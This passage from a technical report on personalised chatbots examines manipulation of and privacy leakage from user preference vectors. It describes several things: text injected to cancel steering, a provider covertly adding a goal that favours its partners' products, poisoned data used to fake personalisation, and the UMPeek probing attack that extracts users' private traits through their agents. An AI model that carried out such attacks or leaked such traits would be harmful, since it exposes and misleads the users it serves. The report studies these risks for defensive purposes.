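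Bounds on the weights and scores limit the harm a manipulated vector can do. Suppose the system rejects any vector whose weights are negative or don't add up to one, and every objective's score lies between 0 and 1. Under the formula for the ideal policy, no permitted vector can then change the odds between two answers by more than a factor of e^(1/β), or about 55 at β = 0.25. At the same β, a single unrestricted weight of 10 could change them by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The system has to check these limits whenever it loads a vector, since a penalty during training doesn't restrict later edits.

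These bounds still let an attacker set the weight on harmlessness to zero. A shared safety floor prevents this by rejecting answers that fail a common safety standard before the user's weights rank the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by another gets a low score. In attempts to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and theirs did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on harmless requests was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A safety floor like this depends on reliable training data, which the SAFER attack corrupts, so developers shouldn't train it on unchecked user feedback.

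A developer can check for tampering by refitting Ana's vector from a separately stored copy of her choices and comparing the result with the vector in use. This won't reveal false choices that were already in the copy.

An attacker who can't access the vector may try to cancel its effect with text, for example in a web page that the chatbot reads. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a 3-billion-parameter model to resist this by receiving control signals through a separate network, which the text can't alter. They steered the model towards 50 concepts, one at a time, and had another language model write additions to the prompt meant to suppress each concept. The model kept 92% of its original concept score when the signals came from example texts, and 88% when they came from a one-sentence description. Two ordinary models that received the concept as an instruction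 in the prompt kept 26% and 19%.

The comparison is less one-sided for a model fine-tuned to follow such instructions, which kept 85%. However, a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, broke 21 of that model's 47 successfully steered concepts, compared with 2 of 37 in the new model with example-based signals. The separate channel doesn't protect against someone who can write directly into the model's activations. Such attacks weakened it about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. Castillo and colleagues tested general concepts, not individual users' preferences.

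### Goals added by the provider

If text can't override the vector, Ana's own instructions may not override it either. If her vector favours the provider's interests, asking the chatbot to behave differently might have little effect.

A provider could add such a goal without changing Ana's weights. In LoRe, for example, the provider could replace her reward, e(x, y)ᵀV w_u, with e(x, y)ᵀ(V w_u + p), where p is a direction that favours its partners' products. Ana could inspect all her weights and find nothing wrong. Aryal and colleagues cite reports of companies adjusting recommendations to promote their own products, but there is no documented case involving a preference vector.

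The provider also decides which answers people compare. Leaving out the two-page answer changed the winner of the five-person vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that adding similar options can also change the winner. A provider could therefore change what a shared model learns without falsifying anyone's choices.

Eldagla and colleagues warn that a malicious actor could use their method to fake personalisation by poisoning a dataset until it appears to contain individual preferences. The preference they planted in PRISM's data shows that this is feasible. A company could advertise high accuracy on such data while its product did nothing for real individuals.

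Swapping users' vectors exposes simpler manipulation, but it would miss planted preferences, because each user's vector would predict that user's doctored choices best. An auditor should therefore run the swap on new choices collected independently from real users. Swapping also can't reveal p, because p is the same for everyone. To look for p, the auditor could fit a population direction to the new choices and check whether the provider's system consistently ranks some products higher than that direction does.

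Letting users see and edit their vectors helps them find and correct changes to their own entries, if the labels are accurate. Edits that override later inferences, as in Meta's system, protect better against a poisoned history than edits that only count as evidence, as in *From Weights to Words*. But someone who takes over Ana's account could use the same controls, so she would also need a record of past edits and a way to undo them.

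## What the vector reveals about the person

Someone who only reads Ana's vector, or watches what it does, may learn things about her that she never chose to share. If the vector makes the chatbot behave differently for her, it contains information about her. Developers often treat compression as a protection, because a vector contains none of the words from the conversations or choices behind it. There is some evidence that compression makes Ana's words harder to quote, but it doesn't remove the information that changes the chatbot's behavior. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which storing key facts instead of full conversations cut the exact recovery of planted strings by 64% to 76%.

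### How few numbers can single someone out

A vector with eight entries, each with four distinguishable levels, allows 4⁸ = 65,536 different profiles. If 1,000 users were spread evenly over them, the chance that anybody else shared Ana's profile would be about 1.5%. Among a million users, about 15 others would share it.

Because real tastes are not spread evenly, people with minority preferences are easier to single out than people with common ones. Suppose that on each entry, independently of the others, 70% of users have the same level and 10% have each of the other three. About 58 in every 1,000 users then have the most common profile. Someone with an unusual level on three entries shares a profile with only about 17 in every 100,000, so a group of 1,000 probably includes nobody else with that profile.

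An attacker who has singled out a vector still needs another record that links the same vector, or a similar one, to a person before they can name that person. Even meaningless numbers can work as an identifier. If Ana's vector differs from Ben's only because of noise in a few choices, the difference reveals nothing about her tastes, but her vector still identifies her for as long as it stays the same.

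### Inferring preferences from behaviour

An outsider may not need to see the vector to learn about the person, because the model's answers also carry information. In the earlier example of ideal policies, the model wrote short answers 55% of the time with Ana's weights and 1% of the time with Ben's. An observer who initially thought the two were equally likely would, after one short answer, be 98% sure that the weights were Ana's. If personalisation were weaker, with short answers 12% of the time for Ana and 8% for Ben, the observer would be only 60% sure, but could ask again to get more evidence.

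Li and colleagues built UMPeek, an attack based on this principle. The attacker is someone Ana's AI agent deals with on her behalf, such as a service provider. They can only send the agent ordinary requests and observe its replies and visible actions. They can't see Ana's account or the agent's memory, or ask the agent to reveal what it knows. UMPeek looks for choices that a request left open. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants when nobody mentioned diet, Ana may be vegetarian, so UMPeek checks whether that would also explain the agent's choices in other tasks. It keeps only claims with enough support and no contradictions.

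The researchers tested the attacks on four benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (PersonaMem-v2), everyday tasks (PersonaLens), software tool use (ETAPP) and questions about long conversations (LoCoMo). They stored user information in three systems: Mem0 and LangMem, which give the agent remembered facts, and Graphiti, which links people and things in a graph that changes over time. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, with credit for finding true facts and a penalty for false claims. UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100.

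The choice of requests accounts for much of this. On a smaller, balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.651 with about 15 follow-up requests, while a fixed sequence of about the same length scored 0.281. The text of the first reply alone scored 0.003, so a developer who checked replies one at a time would have seen almost nothing wrong.

UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it averaged 0.500 with at most three requests, compared with 0.180 for the next-best method. But the test covered only 20 facts per service, all about invented users, and the researchers had confirmed beforehand that the service had stored each one. The test therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary fact about a real person leaks.

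None of these systems stored a learned preference vector. UMPeek doesn't depend on how a system stores its information, so in principle it should work on vectors. The amount it could recover would depend on how strongly the vector changes the agent's behaviour. A vector that predicts Ana's choices no better than a stranger's would reveal little about her to the attacker.

Li and colleagues also tried three defences. PrivacyChecker screens each reply for inappropriate disclosures, and the Theory-of-Mind defence considers what the requester could do with the reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares each choice with the one the agent would make without personalisation, and withholds choices once they reveal too much. The last four columns show how well the agent did its tasks, where higher is better:

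| | Average recovery by UMPeek | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

UMPeek still recovered about 65% of what it did without a defence under the first defence, and about 90% under the second. The third reduced recovery most, but the agent did worse on all four benchmarks than with the Theory-of-Mind defence. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because the choices that reveal Ana's preferences are often the same ones that make the agent useful to her.

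### Sensitive facts in ordinary replies

Personalised replies can also reveal sensitive facts to people who aren't looking for them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer routine messages about hotels, transport, meals and scheduling on behalf of ten invented users. The user's stored memories included records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial trouble. Another model then read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender.

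For a user with diabetes, for instance, the assistant might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentions the condition, but a colleague who handles the booking could work it out. The researchers counted only cases where the task didn't require using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the attribute when the records were absent. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies gives the attribute away:

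| | Ordinary prompt: named | Ordinary prompt: inferred | Privacy prompt: named | Privacy prompt: inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When told not to overshare, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but it could still be inferred in 16% to 25% of cases. Some of these inferences were easy. Huang and colleagues count a reply as naming Judaism only if it contains "Jewish", "Judaism" or "Jew", so a request for a certified kosher meal counts as an indirect clue.

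In one comparison, they removed the names of the conditions from the stored records but left details such as medical supplies. Under the privacy prompt, the guesser identified the attribute from GPT-6.1 Sol's replies on its first try in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the names were present. The memories were text, so this is only indirect evidence about compression into a vector. But it suggests that removing the word that names an attribute does little to hide it if the system keeps the habits that go with it.

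*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a memory leaks if an observer can tell from routine output that it was in the model's input, even if the observer can't read its contents. By that standard, a memory has leaked if it noticeably changed a reply to which it wasn't relevant.

### Reading the vector or the activations

An attacker who obtains the vectors can look for attributes more directly. If they already know some users' religion, for example, they can train a classifier to predict religion from those users' vectors, then apply it to Ana's. Eight entries with four levels each hold at most 16 bits, far too little to store her conversations, but a yes-or-no attribute takes only one bit.

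An attacker's examples must come from the same training run as the vector, because weights aren't comparable between runs. PRISM would suit a test of this attack, since its participants also described their backgrounds. The evidence so far comes from related kinds of data.

The closest results on language models concern activations. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies models split across several computers, which pass hidden states to one another instead of text. The attacker runs some of the layers and has a list of candidate words, such as ten drug names. The attacker computes a hidden state for each candidate, removes the few directions that dominate all the hidden states, and picks the candidate whose hidden state best matches that of some part of the prompt.

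At the best layers, this method identified the correct drug 99.7% of the time, the correct location 98.0% of the time, and the correct legal article in court cases 98.6% of the time. It was much less reliable at some other layers, with accuracy for locations falling to 23% at a middle layer of Qwen3. Hidden states can therefore reveal details of the text even though people can't read them directly.

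However, the attack finds a word in the prompt, which is easier than inferring something about the person who wrote it. A steering vector averaged over many conversations should also reveal less, because the details of each conversation partly cancel out. A system like FleetPilot, which stores a separate vector for each past question, would have less of this protection.

Research on recommender systems offers an analogy, though it did not involve a stored vector. In *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that recommend films and books, and reconstructed their prompts from the scores the models assign to possible next tokens. The attack recovered nearly 65% of the items in users' histories and got age and gender right in 87% of cases.

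A more distant analogy comes from vectors that represent films rather than people. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) identified films from embeddings of their descriptions. They had a language model write new descriptions of 1,000 films, then matched the embeddings of these to the original embeddings. The average of one divided by the correct film's rank was 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 means the correct film always ranked first. Embedding vaguer descriptions without identifying details lowered this score to between 0.43 and 0.51, but it also made the system's recommendations worse. Beková and Alves also cite earlier work in which recommenders' user embeddings revealed private attributes.

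### Detecting whose data went into a vector

An attacker may also try to find out whether Ana's data was used to build a vector, an attack called membership inference. If a clinic computed a steering vector from its patients' records, learning that Ana's record was included would reveal that she was a patient. Ana's own vector is obviously built from her data, so membership inference mainly matters for what is built from many people's data, such as the population direction, the basis functions and steering vectors for general traits.

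Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn about one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. An algorithm A meets the standard if, for every set Q of possible outputs,

P(A(D) is in Q) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in Q) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 2, including a record can make an output up to 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

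Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, apply this to steering vectors computed from pairs of desirable and undesirable answers. Their method takes the difference in hidden states for each pair and scales it so that its length is at most 1. It then averages the n differences and adds random noise to every entry, with standard deviation

σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε).

With 1,000 pairs, ε = 0.4 and δ = 1/(5n), σ is about 0.02. Steering at five layers raises the total ε to 2. Once the noise is in the vector, the guarantee holds for any number of later questions to the model.

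Goel and colleagues report that noisy steering did about as well as ordinary steering on multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, and that it lowered Llama 2's general-knowledge scores by only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The noise weakened steering more in written answers. GPT-4 rated sycophancy at 1.45 out of 10 without steering, 1.57 with ordinary steering and 1.47 with noisy steering, so the noise removed most of an already small effect. Ratings for hallucination and refusal followed the same pattern, though for two other behaviours the noisy vector had a stronger effect than the ordinary one.

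To test for leakage, the researchers planted one of two made-up words in a single record and tried to tell from the steered model's answers which one they had used. With ordinary steering, they were right about 97% of the time for Llama 2 and 99% for Qwen2.5. With noise, this fell to about 86% and 71%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Putting the error rates for Llama 2 into the paper's own formula gives a measured ε of about 2.1, not the reported 0.6, so the real protection may be no better than the guarantee.

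The guarantee also applies to each record separately. If Ana supplied 20 records, the ε for all of them together is 20 times larger, so an ε of 2 becomes 40, which gives practically no protection. A developer can avoid this by combining each person's records into a single contribution before averaging.

### What the other defences give up

Adding noise works far less well for one person's vector than for a pooled one, because σ grows as n falls. Suppose Ana's vector is the average of only 20 scaled differences, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 1/(5n) as before. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise would typically be about 50 times longer than the longest possible vector, compared with 1.3 times for 1,000 records. Compressing the vector to six entries would reduce this to about twice as long, which is still too much. The noise would also hide only Ana's individual choices. To hide her preferences as a whole,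 her vector would have to look as if it could have come from Ben's choices, and it could then no longer steer the model toward what she prefers.

Noise can be just as damaging when added to activations. Lyu and colleagues tried an existing method that adds noise to hidden states and found no setting that both stopped their attack and kept the model useful.

Keeping data on Ana's device avoids some of these problems, as long as the vector stays there too. The federated method of Koo and colleagues doesn't keep it there. In each training round Ana takes part in, her device sends the server a mean and a variance for each of the vector's 32 entries. The server passes these on to other users' devices and uses the means to sort users into groups. The researchers' main experiments measure the quality of the answers, not what someone could learn about a user from these numbers. The method is also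 designed to separate users with different preferences, which makes it easier to see which group somebody belongs to.

*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) proposes a method that keeps the whole profile on the user's device. A large model on the server drafts text without seeing the profile, and a model on the device modifies the draft. An attacker could infer users' attributes every time when the server had the full profile, and 55% of the time from the question alone. The new method raised the 55% rate only slightly. Much of what the provider can learn about Ana therefore comes from her questions, and protecting her vector doesn't change that.

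Removing names from the training data protects contributors, but it makes it harder to learn what individuals want. Kalra and colleagues trained their method with and without labels showing who made each choice. In simulated kitchen tasks, where each user wanted a robot to do a different job, the loss was much larger in the robot's behaviour than in the predictions:

| Number of jobs | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy without | Robot's success with labels | Success without |
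|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

A small drop in accuracy can therefore hide a large loss of personalisation, though the robot results may not carry over to chatbots.

Another approach is to send a vector without a name but change it every time. Ding, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers*, point out that a fixed vector attached to anonymous text acts as a new user ID. In their method, Ana's device learns a centre for her vector and sends a random point near it with each message. They tested this on 1,435 people's reviews of Kindle books, where a model had to predict the rating. These are averages over three language models, and the last column assumes that the server knows every user's centre:

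| | Accuracy | Messages attributed to the wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| No user vector | 74.9% | – |
| Fixed vector | 80.0% | 0% |
| Random vector, most noise | 78.8% | 71% |

With the random vectors, personalisation lost about a quarter of its benefit, and the server attributed 71% of messages to the wrong user. It still got the other 29% right, when guessing among 1,435 people would almost never succeed. If the server could also tell that several messages came from the same person, it could average their vectors and remove much of the noise. Running the whole model on the phone would avoid sending the vector, but a 1.8-billion-parameter model took 84 seconds to respond there, compared with less than a tenth of a second on the server.

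### Inferred preferences under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition in Article 4 makes no exception for inferred information or for numbers that people can't interpret, so a preference vector linked to Ana's account is personal data. Replacing her name with a code doesn't change this if someone could use other information to link the code to her. Recital 26 lists singling a person out as one way of identifying them.

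Article 4 also defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests and behaviour. Fitting a vector to Ana's choices closely matches this definition. The provider may profile her only if it has a legal basis, such as her consent. Ana can ask for a copy of her data, have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, object to the profiling or have the data erased. Her right to take data to another provider is narrower because it covers only data she has provided, which probably includes her choices but not the vector inferred from them.

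The rules are stricter when the consequences are more serious or the data are more sensitive. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Giving Ana shorter chatbot answers would hardly have such an effect, but using the same vector to refuse her a loan could. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal religious beliefs or political opinions, or that concern health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A provider might struggle to tell whether this covers an unlabelled vector, because an entry learned from food choices might correlate with religion without anyone intending it.

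These rights are also difficult to apply to a list of numbers. Erasing Ana's vector would not remove her influence on the shared basis functions. Article 12 requires providers to answer access requests in an intelligible form, and eight unexplained numbers would probably not meet that requirement. The right to correct inaccurate data is of little use to Ana when an entry has no reliable label.
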